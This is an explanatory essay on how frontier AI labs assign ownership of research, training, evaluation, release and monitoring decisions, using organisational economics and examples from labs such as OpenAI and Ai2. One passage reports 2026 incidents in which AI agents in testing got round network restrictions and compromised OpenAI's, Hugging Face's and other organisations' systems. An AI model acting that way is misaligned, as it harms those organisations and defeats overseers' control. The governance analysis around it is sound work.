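# How frontier AI labs divide responsibility among research, training, evaluation, governance and product

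## What a frontier lab does and which decisions need an owner

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current ability and sells access to them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI are among the best known. Each must decide what to research, what to train, how to test the model, whether to release it and how it should behave once customers have it. Different teams do this work, and they often want different things from the same model.

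A *decision right* is the recognised authority to settle a question, such as whether a training run starts. An *accountable owner* is the one named person who answers for a result, whoever does the work. Neither necessarily matches the *reporting line*, the chain of managers who set a person's goals, pay and promotion. For example, a safety researcher can have the authority to delay a launch even though a manager who wants the launch decides her bonus.

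### One model, from research idea to daily use

A model goes through roughly eight steps, and someone has to make a decision at each one. Labs assign these decisions differently, so the roles below are typical and do not describe any one company.

| Step | Decision | Role that usually takes it |
|---|---|---|
| Research idea | Which questions deserve people and chips | Research leadership |
| Small experiments | Which results have earned a place in a large run | Training lead |
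| Pre-training | Final architecture and data, and when the run starts | Training lead, within the compute that executives grant |
| Post-training | Which skills and behaviour to train, and which version goes forward | Training lead, with product |
| Evaluation | What to test, on which version, and what the results mean | Evaluation team |
| Internal deployment | Which staff may use the model, with what tools and network access | Platform and security |
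| Release | Whether to release, to whom and with which safeguards | Chief executive or delegate, on advice from governance |
| Monitoring in use | When to restrict, retrain or withdraw the model | Product, with safety and security staff |

Governance staff write the lab's safety rules and prepare the evidence for release decisions. The platform consists of the shared clusters, serving systems, test environments and access controls used to run models.

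Researchers try ideas on small models first, since a failed small run uses little compute. The research institute Ai2 did this on Tülu 3, an open project released in November 2024. According to Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, the team ran about 80% of its experiments on a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), about 19% on one with 70 billion and only a handful on one with 405 billion. It evaluated about 1,000 saved model versions. The article also recommends keeping long-term research apart from the teams that build the next model, because those teams think only one or two models ahead.

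Pre-training is the first large training run, on general data. A lab makes only a few such runs a year, so proposed improvements compete for a place in them. The people who make the final decisions on architecture and data are a bottleneck, and Interconnects argues that hiring can do little to relieve it. Their choices can constrain the company for a long time. Analysts at SemiAnalysis claim that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months its gains came only from later training. If they are right, the people who made the decisions for that one run determined the starting point for several flagship models.

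Post-training is the later training that shapes a model's behaviour and skills, for example by rewarding it when it completes a task. It runs more or less continuously and involves more people. At OpenAI, some software engineers post-train models themselves, according to the newsletter Engineering Leadership, and researchers and engineers sometimes work in the same team. Research and product are already hard to separate at this step.

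An evaluation is a planned test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. SiliconANGLE (2025) described the job of OpenAI's head of preparedness as developing threat models (accounts of how a model could lead to severe harm), running capability evaluations and setting risk thresholds. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company picks a version to test during development if its forecasts suggest a severe risk before release. The document is a frontier safety framework, a lab's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it must do when a model reaches a threshold.

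Labs often use a model internally before any public release, which is called internal deployment. Staff may have the model write code or run experiments, which gives it access to company systems that no customer's copy would have. A release gate is a point that a model may not pass until it meets set conditions and a named person agrees. The evidence at a gate may be a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Some labs also bring in an outside assessor, an independent organisation that examines their models, safeguards or conduct.

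OpenAI (2025) assigned the work after release to platform safety teams, which write usage policies, monitor how people use the models, act against abuse and report what they learn to the safety teams earlier in the process. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* grouped the whole sequence into three stages, pairing research with sealed test environments, internal deployment with alignment tests and close monitoring, and external deployment with protection against misuse and misalignment at scale.

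### Why the habits of a software company fit badly

A frontier lab runs its chat application, its coding tool and the API it sells to developers on the same model, whereas an ordinary software firm can usually give each product its own code and manager. A change to the model that helps one product may hurt another, and no single product manager can weigh the gain against the loss.

A lab also learns what a model can do only after training it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that developers cannot design specific behaviours as they would in traditional software and are "sort of growing" the model instead. Testing reveals only part of what the model can do, and OpenAI treats any single round of capability testing as a lower bound because better tools or prompts may later draw out more. A training lead therefore cannot promise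 in advance that a model will meet a specification, and the people who test the model may know things about it that the people who trained it do not.

Harm can also occur before release. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes incidents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity tests between May and July 2026, drawing on a brief by a UN-established scientific panel. AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) got round network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own test transcripts and found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the live systems of real organisations.

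A check placed only at public release would have come too late in the OpenAI case. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, and that the earlier ones also need a named person responsible for them: which training environments to filter, which evaluations to run, which incidents to class as minor. OpenAI's framework partly addresses these earlier stages. A model that reaches its "High" threshold needs security controls during development and safeguards against severe harm before deployment. At the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also requires those safeguards during development, regardless of its release plans.

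### Doing, answering, deciding and advising

Suppose a lab wants to release a model with a monitor that watches for cyberattacks. Engineers do the work of building the monitor. The head of safety might be the accountable owner, who has to explain herself if the monitor fails. The chief executive holds the decision right over the release. The lab consults lawyers and outside experts but may ignore their advice.

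Companies often record such roles in a RACI chart, which marks people as responsible, accountable, consulted or informed. In *What Companies Get Wrong About Decision Rights*, Greer, Jordan and Sytch (2026) insist that each decision have only one accountable person, who also makes the final call. But when they polled 30 partners at a consultancy that had used RACI for years, half thought the accountable person had the final say and half thought the responsible person did. In a lab, it helps to distinguish accountability from the right to decide, because the person who answers for safety is often not the person who approves the launch.

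Under OpenAI's written rules, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, accepts any remaining risk and funds the safeguards. The board may reverse that decision. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation.

RAPID, another scheme for assigning roles, separates those who recommend, agree, perform, give input and decide. According to Harvard Business Review, a proposal cannot move forward without the people in the "agree" role. On paper, the Safety Advisory Group only recommends, so a proposal can move forward without its agreement.

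Rosenbacke and colleagues would not count that as control, because their definition requires an identifiable person who can stop a system and who answers for failing to. They also distinguish the technical ability to stop a system from the authority to do so. OpenAI can halt a model's output in research workloads within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. How much that speed helps depends on who may give the instruction and whether that person would give it during an expensive run.

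### Quality, safety and compute

Who owns a model depends on whether the question is about quality, safety or compute. Training and product leads usually answer for quality, meaning whether the model works well. For safety, meaning whether the model can cause serious harm, a lab may name risk owners, each accountable for keeping one identified risk at an acceptable level. Some companies also use the three lines model, which separates the people who take and manage risk from those who oversee them and those who audit both groups. The owner of compute decides who may use the chips, for what and for how long. Interconnects names compute as the biggest bottleneck on training projects, which gives its owner influence over quality and safety, whether or not anyone intended it.

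OpenAI's experience in August 2026 shows how closely the three connect. The company tightened its safeguards after the Hugging Face breach and after finding that Astra, a model in development, might have reached a critical level of cyber capability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the compute overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%, so the safety requirement also became a large demand on compute.

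Researchers also lost time. OpenAI paused two weeks of reinforcement-learning training aimed at deployment and held back its largest planned run of that kind, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Amelia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, said the training runs first had to meet the new requirements. However long that took, she said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads." Someone has to be able to weigh safety requirements against research time, and a person responsible for only one of them will tend to do it badly.

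### Three forms of blurred ownership

Ownership is blurred when a decision or result has no owner, several owners, or an owner who lacks the authority or resources to act.

- **No owner:** engineers notice odd network traffic from a test environment, and it is nobody's job to find out what it means.
- **Several owners:** the heads of research and product each believe they approve the final version, and they approve different ones.
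- **An owner without authority or resources:** the safety lead answers for monitoring but can neither obtain the chips to run it nor delay the launch.

A real incident resembles the first example. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. The warning may have had no owner, or its owner may have misread it, and the published account doesn't give enough detail to tell which.

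Better-documented cases come from outside AI. At a medical technology company that Greer and colleagues advised, the chief executive, the head of human resources and the business unit leaders each thought they owned decisions about headcount. They were actually arguing over several different decisions. The company made the finance chief responsible for the annual budget, human resources for proposing the overall headcount, and the business units for filling approved posts.

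A venture capital firm had the opposite problem. The associate who had studied a start-up most closely, and who should have made the decision, wanted to invest. A senior partner in effect decided against it, and the start-up later became worth more than a billion dollars. Consultants chose these stories about their own clients to make a point, so the stories illustrate the mechanism but don't show how common it is. The same consultants saw an e-commerce company list thousands of decisions, with roles for each, in a spreadsheet that its teams opened only once.

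Something similar can happen in model training. Interconnects warns of teams that force their way into a major project so they can say they contributed, and of leaders who impose a technical choice that the experiments do not support. In the second case, the training lead is still responsible for the model even though someone else made the decision that shaped it.

### What outsiders can see

Published frameworks are the most detailed public source on who decides, but they describe what labs intend to do. They also go out of date. OpenAI's current text on decision roles dates from April 2025, and in August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the document. Some frameworks leave out who makes the decisions. One company's framework listed three stages, "plan; evaluate and mitigate; and decide", but gave too little detail on which bodies take part. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety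 Frameworks* (2025) gave it 25% for reporting on its governance structure.

Legal duties produce a different kind of disclosure. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new laws in California and the European Union. The document's section on responsibility assigns compliance to two legal entities, one American and one Irish, and refers readers to the older framework for detail on deployment decisions. The section identifies whom a regulator should contact but gives little information about which manager can stop a training run. Lawsuits can make internal emails and sworn statements public, but only on the points in dispute.

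Internal deployment is the least understood area. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that far less is known about decisions to deploy models internally than about public releases, and cites researchers who suspect that labs may largely lack internal governance of these decisions.

Job advertisements give a rough picture of where a company is growing. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) found that research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI in early March 2026, while sales and related work made up 31% and 28%. They caution that advertisements show the posts a company wants to fill and may reveal little about its current staff.

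Press accounts of internal memos get closer to the real reporting lines. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, for example, reported from a memo that OpenAI's safety department would come under its vice president of research and safety. But companies dispute such reports. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times wrote that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, and OpenAI replied that the team still existed. Both accounts could be partly true if staff moved while the team kept its name.

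## Why organisations split jobs and why they join them

Even if a lab gives every decision a single owner, it must choose how many decisions each owner gets. The engineer who trains a model could also test it, or the lab could hire someone else to test it. The main reason economists give for splitting such jobs is that people neglect the task that pays less. Software designers have argued for joining them, because teams that rarely talk build parts that fit together badly. These arguments were about schools, factories, sales forces and computer programs, so they apply to AI labs only by analogy.

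### One worker with two tasks

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure some of them better than others. They began with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not cover. In the model, the opponents can be right, because rewarding one task also draws time away from the others.

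The worker chooses how much effort to put into each task. She adds effort until the extra earnings no longer make up for the extra burden, such as time or fatigue. Economists call two tasks substitutes if working more on one makes work on the other more burdensome.

Suppose an engineer at a lab both ships models and checks them for faults. Call her effort on shipping e₁ and her effort on checking e₂, and let her personal cost be

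cost = ½(e₁² + e₂²) + 0.5 × e₁ × e₂

The last term makes the tasks substitutes. The lab rewards each unit of shipping with 1 and each unit of checking with 0.6, whether in money, promotion prospects or praise. She sets the marginal cost of each task equal to its reward:

e₁ + 0.5 × e₂ = 1

e₂ + 0.5 × e₁ = 0.6

The solution is about 0.93 for shipping and 0.13 for checking. She does only a seventh as much checking as shipping, even though checking earns 60% as much per unit.

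Suppose a rival announces a new model and the lab raises the shipping reward to 1.2. She stops checking entirely, even though the lab has not cut the reward for checking, because each hour she spends checking now means giving up more reward from shipping. With these numbers, she stops checking whenever the reward for shipping is at least twice the reward for checking.

If the lab gives the checking to a second person, whose cost of effort is ½e₂², she chooses e₂ = 0.6. The shipping reward no longer affects her choice.

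| Arrangement | Shipping reward | Checking reward | Shipping effort | Checking effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person does both | 1 | 0.6 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| One person does both | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Two people, one task each | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The lab could instead keep one engineer and pay her more for checking. If the shipping reward stayed at 1, the lab would have to raise the checking reward to 0.95 to get 0.6 units of checking from her, and her shipping would fall to 0.7 units. Two people would supply 1 unit of shipping and 0.6 units of checking at the original rewards.

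The example assumes that the second person needs no salary beyond her reward and no time to learn how the model works, and that she loses nothing when she takes over from the first. It also assumes that neither person cares about the result for its own sake and that the lab can measure both people's effort exactly. In practice, a checker who reports no faults may have examined a sound model thoroughly or barely looked at a bad one. The example covers only effort, not whether anybody acts on what the checker finds.

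Holmstrom and Milgrom address the measurement problem in their full model, where results depend partly on luck and workers dislike risky pay. The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the rewards should be for any task that competes with it. If the engineer does some checking out of professional pride and the lab cannot measure it, their formula reduces the reward for shipping. With the costs above, the reduction is half of what a unit of checking is worth to the lab, before any further reduction for risk. In an extreme case, where the unmeasured work is essential, the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus. This can still work because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume people will do some work without extra pay and will divide it as their employer asks.

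They then consider an employer who can divide many small tasks between two identical workers. Each task should go to only one worker, because sharing it would make both workers' pay depend on the same luck. One worker should get the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong rewards, and the other should get the tasks that are hard to measure, with weaker rewards and a lighter load. A lab that followed this advice might give a bonus to staff who meet training deadlines and a steady salary to staff who look for unknown dangers.

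Holmstrom and Milgrom's evidence comes from sales staff and fast food. Among electronics firms, the difficulty of measuring individual sales best predicted whether a firm employed its own sales force or used independent agents. Franchise holders at chains such as McDonald's kept at least 90% of their sales, while managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. Both findings support the link between measurement and pay, but they are much less direct evidence on whether a separate checker makes a product safer. Holmstrom and Milgrom also warn that an employer cannot always separate output from quality, since a worker can trade attention to detail for speed. A training engineer with a separate checker can still be careless, and may become more so if she expects the checker to catch her mistakes.

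### Why two advocates may find more than one neutral analyst

A second argument for splitting jobs concerns the search for information. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) asked why courts and other institutions so often hear two people argue opposite causes instead of appointing one neutral investigator. Their answer applies when an employer cannot see how hard an investigator searches and can reward her only according to the decision that follows.

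A lab that has released a model to a few hundred customers could widen access, withdraw the model or leave things as they are. If it asks one analyst to look for reasons on both sides and rewards her if her findings change the plan, she has an incentive to stop looking once she finds a strong reason to widen access. An equally strong reason to withdraw the model would cancel out the first, leaving the plan unchanged and her without the reward. Rewarding her when the plan stays the same doesn't help either, because she could earn that reward without searching.

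The lab can avoid the problem by appointing two advocates. One earns a reward if the lab widens access to the model, and the other if the lab withdraws it. Each therefore gains from searching for evidence that supports her side. If both succeed, the decision maker sees both findings, which the single analyst had no reason to produce together.

Each advocate also has a reason to hide anything that helps the other, so the arrangement works best when both can find the important evidence independently. A product team with hundreds of staff and full access to the model would have a large advantage over a single safety researcher without full access. The decision maker must also be impartial, and a chief executive with investors waiting for revenue may not be. If the second advocate starts only after the first has reported, the employer can tie the second's reward to what the first found and may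 pay less overall, but the decision takes longer.

The argument above also depends on the employer paying for decisions rather than directly for evidence. *Partisan Advocates*, a later paper in the Bulletin of Economic Research, extends the theory to contracts that reward the information provided as well. It still finds that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones, especially when they argue opposing causes. A lab may want a neutral tester for reasons other than cost, such as the trust of outsiders.

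### A veto without information

Splitting jobs achieves little if the checker cannot get the information she needs. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a subordinate proposes a project and a superior can overrule him. Each spends effort to learn how good the possible projects are. If the superior learns this, she picks the project she prefers. If she doesn't, she approves his proposal, because it is probably acceptable and an alternative chosen blindly could be much worse.

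Suppose a reviewer has a 20% chance of understanding a proposed release for herself and the team that built the model has a 90% chance. Although she can veto any release, she makes an informed choice, and so controls the decision, in only 20% of cases. In another 72% (80% of 90%), she knows too little and the team's preference prevails. In the remaining 8%, neither side knows enough and nothing goes ahead.

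Several ordinary conditions make this worse. A reviewer with many projects has less time for each, and a short deadline leads her to investigate only briefly. If she trusts the team enough, she may approve a project without investigating at all. Getting involved late has a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole give the example of outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only once it is finished.

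The reviewed team may also withhold what it knows. A subordinate who can be overruled gains from informing his superior only if her preferred project is likely enough to suit him. If her project would suit him 30% of the time, and he has a 90% chance of identifying his own favourite without her help, he does better by keeping quiet. So a superior with a veto can end up less informed, particularly where the two sides want different things.

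Aghion and Tirole point to one way for a reviewer who knows less than the team to get the information she needs. If some projects would do serious damage, she can refuse to approve anything until the team shows that its proposal is not one of them. The team then has to inform her to get its release. Its assurance would not be enough, so this works only if the team can provide evidence she can check, such as test logs or access to the model itself. The company must also accept a delay when that evidence is missing.

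Real authority can also exceed formal authority. If OpenAI's chief executive had no time to study the evidence and simply followed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, the group would control decisions that it has no formal right to make.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, when a superior investigates more, the subordinate expects to be overruled more often and puts less effort into finding good projects. The two economists contrast this with ordinary monitoring, where both sides know in advance what counts as wrong and more checking improves behaviour. A lab should therefore lose little initiative by checking whether a team ran the required tests, but it could lose a good deal by second-guessing the team's research choices.

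### What gets lost between teams

Conway (1968) argued in *How Do Committees Invent?* that an organisation that designs a system will produce a copy of its own communication structure. Engineers now call this Conway's law. Conway reasoned that if two parts of a system exchange anything, their designers must have agreed on how, whereas designers of unconnected parts had nothing to negotiate. A diagram of the connections between the parts will therefore match a diagram of the contacts between the design groups, except that one group may have built several parts.

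His best-known example involves compilers, programs that translate code into instructions a computer can run. A research organisation assigned five people to write a compiler for the language COBOL and three to write one for ALGOL. The COBOL compiler ran in five phases and the ALGOL compiler in three.

Conway put "proof" in quotation marks when he made this argument, and he conceded in a note that it might be trivial, depending on what counts as negotiation. Later researchers have found some support for it in software. Wikipedia's *Conway's law* lists supportive case studies, including one that University of Maryland researchers conducted with Microsoft. Softpanorama, a website about software, summarises a Harvard Business School team's finding that distributed teams tend to build more modular products, meaning products made of separable parts. The law is harder to apply to a neural network,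 because a trained model has no distinct component for each team that worked on it. It fits the systems around the model better, such as data systems, filters and monitors.

When groups in a lab don't talk to each other, the lab can miss a design because nobody is in a position to propose it. For example, a safety group that never talks to the staff who run post-training can still build a filter around the finished model. The lab then ends up with a filter, even if training the model to behave differently would have worked better.

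Letting everyone talk to everyone takes a lot of time, because a group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which Conway rounds to half the square of the headcount. Ten people form 45 pairs, and 100 people form 4,950. Even a moderately small organisation has to restrict communication so that people can get work done, and each restriction makes some designs harder to pursue. Conway also thought that managers hire too many designers because they fear blame if they miss a deadline with money unspent. He pointed out that two people working for a year cost as much as 100 people working for a week, but the two groups would not build the same system. Adding safety reviewers to a lab also increases the communication needed, since each reviewer has to talk to the people whose work she reviews.

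Teams also lose information when they hand over work. The person passing it on has to write down what she knows, and the next person has to read and understand it. Some things never get written down, such as why the team dropped a data source or which strange result everyone decided to ignore. The odd network traffic at OpenAI in May 2026 may be an example.

Small losses at each handover compound over a long sequence. The eight steps from a research idea to monitoring in use involve seven handovers if a different team takes each step. If each handover preserved 90% of what matters (an invented figure), the last team would receive about 48% of what the first one knew. If one team handled four consecutive steps, only four handovers would remain and the figure would rise to about 66%. A later team can often recover lost details by asking, but only if it knows there is something to ask about.

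Late discovery also makes a fault less likely to be corrected, because correcting it costs more. Aghion and Tirole consider a superior who can stop a project after it has started, but only at a cost. She does so only when the harm she would prevent exceeds that cost. Suppose a fault in the training data will cost a lab $5 million, and that stopping the run costs $1 million in the first week and $8 million near the end. A reviewer who sees the fault in the first week stops the run, but a reviewer with the same authority and the same facts who sees it near the end lets the run finish. If the fault could seriously harm people outside the lab, the lab's own costs are a poor guide to the right decision, but they will still influence whoever makes it.

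### When each arrangement works better

The case for splitting depends on the two tasks competing. In the example of the engineer who ships and checks, the plus sign before the last term of her cost represents this competition. With a minus sign, each task makes the other easier, as when an engineer who studies a model's failures learns how to train the next version. At the original rewards of 1 and 0.6, one person doing both then chooses about 1.73 units of shipping and 1.47 of checking, more than the 1 and 0.6 that two separate people would supply. Raising the shipping reward to 1.2 increases her checking to 1.6, whereas with the plus sign the same raise reduced it to zero.

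Diagnosing a training run that has gone wrong is probably one of the tasks that help each other, which is one reason training teams work closely together. Deciding whether one's own model is safe enough to launch on schedule is one of the tasks that compete. One job title, such as "testing", can cover both, so a lab may need to divide the job according to the decisions it involves and how they affect each other.

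Handover losses must be large to outweigh a strong conflict of interest. When the tasks compete and shipping pays 1, a separate checker supplies 0.6 units of checking and an engineer who does both jobs supplies 0.13. The separate checker could waste up to 78% of her effort because of poor information and still deliver more. When shipping pays 1.2, any useful checking she does is an improvement. All checking counts equally in these figures, but one missed fault may matter more than everything else she finds. If only the people who built the model could recognise that fault, a separate checker who has little contact with them may be worse than an insider with a conflict of interest.

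Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument concerns who rewards a person and for what, while Conway's concerns whom she talks to, so a lab can act on both. It can place a safety engineer inside the training team, with the same meetings and logs, and have a manager outside the team decide her pay and promotion. Banks and spaceflight agencies have long used versions of this separation. The risks are that she may come to share the team's hopes for the model, or that the team may stop speaking freely around her. Aghion and Tirole's result on withheld information suggests giving her direct access to the data, so that she does not have to rely on the team to share it.

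The case for splitting jobs also depends on an organisation's size and deadlines. Ten people can discuss everything with one another, and a lab that small may gain little from formal divisions beyond a second opinion on its riskiest decisions. In a company of several thousand, most people can't confer with one another, so managers have to decide who does. If a decision will be urgent, the reviewer needs to start well before the deadline, or she won't have time to use her authority.

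Conway advised organising a design effort according to its need for communication. He added that the organisation has to stay flexible, because this need changes whenever the design does and the first design is almost never the best. However, Verraes (2022) notes in *Conway's Law Doesn't Apply to Rigid Designs* that many companies rearrange their teams to get the software they want and do not get it, because a reorganisation cannot fix a system that is already too rigid to change. A lab that brings its safety and training staff together after pre-training can still improve the later stages, but it will be working with a base model that the two groups shaped while they were apart.

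## Research direction and the training run

The research side of a frontier lab must choose what to explore over several years, such as a new architecture, and also deliver the next model. The next model has a deadline and can be judged by its test scores and against rivals, whereas exploration may produce nothing measurable for years. If the same people do both jobs and their managers reward visible results, Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument implies that they will neglect exploration.

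### Exploration and the next model

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and used to lead post-training for Ai2's Olmo models, separates the two jobs partly because he considers long-term goals fragile. He would keep both teams within the research division.

The two teams still depend on each other. In the 2024 Interconnects article *OLMoE and the hidden simplicity in training better foundation models*, Lambert observed that labs gain abilities in roughly the same order. A lab needs stable training at the scale of GPT-3.5 before it can train at the scale of GPT-4. It needs a large model before it can distil a cheap one, which means training a small model on the large one's output. The head of research therefore cannot choose directions freely, because some require a model the delivery team has not yet built.

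OpenAI has both a chief scientist and a chief research officer. Mark Chen was chief research officer in July 2026, according to Jackson Chen's Engadget article *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026). The two titles suggest a division between setting long-term direction and running the research organisation, but they don't show which person can change the plan for a pre-training run.

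One drawback of a separate exploratory team is that executives can close it more easily. OpenAI shut down its video generator Sora in March 2026 and then moved the staff of OpenAI for Science into other research teams, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI sees executive departures amid enterprise pivot, pullback from 'side quests'* (2026). Bill Peebles, the researcher behind Sora, wrote as he left that "cultivating entropy is the only way for a research lab to thrive long-term," though he was not neutral, having just lost his project. Both projects also made products for customers, so the closures are weak evidence that OpenAI gave up on long-term research.

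Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, had a team for its image and video tool, Grok Imagine. In November 2026, The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* reported that xAI, by then called SpaceX Super Intelligence, had laid off about 60 people, who made up most of the team. A lab that organises staff around one kind of output can stop that work quickly, but it may lose people whose knowledge would have helped its other models.

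### Why the training recipe needs an owner

A training recipe is the set of choices behind a model, including the architecture, the data, the order of training stages and the settings for each stage. Many people propose changes to the recipe, and its owner decides which to accept. The right decision depends on whether the lab can undo the change.

Suppose a lab values the model from its current recipe at 100, and a researcher proposes a change with a 95% chance of raising the value to 105 and a 5% chance of ruining the run. If the lab can afford only one pre-training run, the change lowers the expected value to 99.75, and the owner should refuse it. In post-training, the lab can throw away a failed version and keep the old one, so the expected value is 104.75, less the cost of the attempt, and the owner should usually agree.

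These numbers exaggerate the contrast, because a lab can often restart a failed pre-training run from a saved version. But the risk still influences designs. Meta wanted stable training for Llama 3, so it chose a standard architecture over a mixture of experts, in which only part of the network processes each piece of text. A mixture of experts can save a lot of computation, though, as Ai2's tests with OLMoE showed. Lambert wrote in the Interconnects article on OLMoE that luck often decides whether a run produces a leading model or fails.

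A single owner, or a small group, can also see combined risks that the people proposing individual changes cannot. If ten researchers each propose a change with a 5% chance of ruining the run, each can accurately describe the risk as small, but the ten changes together have about a 40% chance of ruining it if the risks are independent. Someone therefore needs the authority to reject even good ideas when the run already contains enough new ones.

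*Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2's technical report on a later family of its models, describes how the team chose data for midtraining, a stage between pre-training and post-training. Short runs of 5 to 10 billion tokens (pieces of text) let many researchers test individual data sources in parallel. When they had enough promising sources, they combined them in a full run of 100 billion tokens to find out whether the sources still helped when mixed. They completed five major rounds of these combined tests. Someone still had to weigh one group's data against another's to choose the final mixture.

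Post-training allows far more attempts. Ai2 evaluated roughly 1,000 saved models for Tülu 3. According to Interconnects, the team ran most of its experiments at the smallest model size, where a run took 8 or 32 Nvidia H100 chips and finished within a day. A run at the largest size took 256 chips for several days, or at least 16 times as much chip time. The whole project used 100 to 600 chips for four to five months and had more than 20 authors.

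Tülu 3 was not a frontier-scale project. The team started from base models that Meta had pre-trained and aimed to improve about ten evaluations, whereas Lambert says frontier labs track hundreds. Everyone can look at the same ten results, but when there are hundreds, two teams can each find tests on which their own version wins. A lab then needs someone to choose between the versions, even when another attempt would be cheap.

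### Small core teams

Lambert's advice on organising this work draws partly on off-the-record conversations with leaders at frontier labs. He recommends keeping the core modelling teams small as the company grows and separating teams only where they do not need to design something together. One team might develop post-training methods while another works on the model's character or prepares versions for developers. He also recommends that engineers stay close to the researchers, because the engineers have to build tools for a model that does not exist yet.

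A lab can then do most of its growing outside the group that makes the final choices, by adding people who find and clean data, write evaluations or connect the model to web search. In 2024, Lambert wrote that OpenAI was hiring rapidly while some of its core teams stayed much the same size. Pre-training researchers, he wrote, were the smallest group but received the largest share of the chips. Friends of his who had joined OpenAI's post-training team were often collecting data or working on one narrow topic.

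Most of the failures Lambert lists involve people adding work to a model for reasons other than the work's quality. A manager may insist on including a colleague's work so the colleague has something to show, or a senior director may block a release until it contains results from her own department. The contributor gets credit whether or not the work helps, while whoever owns the training recipe takes on another risk of failure. Lambert's remedy is to let the people training the models pass information upwards, since they find out first what works.

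The main weakness of this account is that outsiders cannot check it. Lambert doesn't name his sources or say which lab supplied which lesson. He also credits Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google's Gemini group with a good training culture partly because they release strong models quickly, so those releases cannot also be evidence that the culture produced the models.

### Specialist teams and the merged model

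Post-training is becoming too complicated for a small team to do alone. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* (June 2026), Lambert discussed the problem with Timbers, a researcher who was about to leave Ai2. He recalled that Olmo 3 had strained Ai2's capacity to organise people. Its post-training recipe stayed close to Tülu 3's partly because the organisation had barely changed. Conway's law may therefore apply more to the recipe than to the finished model.

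Several developers now let specialist teams train separate models and then combine the results. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, describe a version that the Chinese company Xiaomi used for its model MiMo-V2-Flash. Training has three stages:

1. The lab fine-tunes a base model on broad data to create a shared starting point.
2. Separate teams copy that model and train each copy with reinforcement learning on one subject, such as mathematics or software engineering.
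3. The lab trains a final model, the student, to imitate the specialists.

In the third stage, the student writes its own answer to a question and the specialist in that subject scores every token. The training signal for each token is

log(specialist's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the specialist gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the signal is about +0.69 and training makes the token more likely. If the specialist gives it 0.1 and the student gives it 0.4, the signal is about −1.39 and training makes the token less likely. The signal is zero when the two probabilities are equal.

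Ma and colleagues compared this method with five others on a 30-billion-parameter model, using mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. On their scale, a model scores 0% if it does no better than the shared starting point and 100% if it matches the specialists. Each method implies a different way of dividing the work.

| How the lab combines the subjects | Share of specialists' gains kept |
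|---|---|
| Train on all subjects in one run | 88% |
| Train on one subject after another | 78% |
| Train the student on answers the specialists wrote | 82% |
| Average the specialists' parameters | 33% |
| Add up the specialists' changes to the parameters | 86% |
| Have specialists score the student's own answers | 94% |

The second row shows how one team can damage another's work. Training covered instruction following, then mathematics, then software engineering. Mathematics scores fell during the software stage, and the final model kept only 57% of the possible gain in mathematics. If three teams had owned those stages, the mathematics team would have been held accountable for a loss it did not cause.

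Training separate specialist models avoids much of this problem. Each team can choose its own settings, and a failed run in one subject does not stop the others. But the comparison covers three subjects, and the researchers were testing their own method. When they applied it to MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters, the merged model beat its specialists on five of seven benchmarks and fell slightly short on the other two. They did not report how the rival methods performed at that size.

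The arrangement still needs a central owner, because the specialists have to remain similar enough to combine. Nvidia had trouble with this on *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a student model that learned from more than ten specialists. In a passage Lambert read out, Nvidia's researchers explained that specialists with substantially different training did not merge well. They said this happened because they had developed the specialists and the student in parallel. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a later model for which Nvidia started the specialists and the student from the same saved version. Someone therefore has to choose that version before the teams separate, and replacing it later could waste work in every subject.

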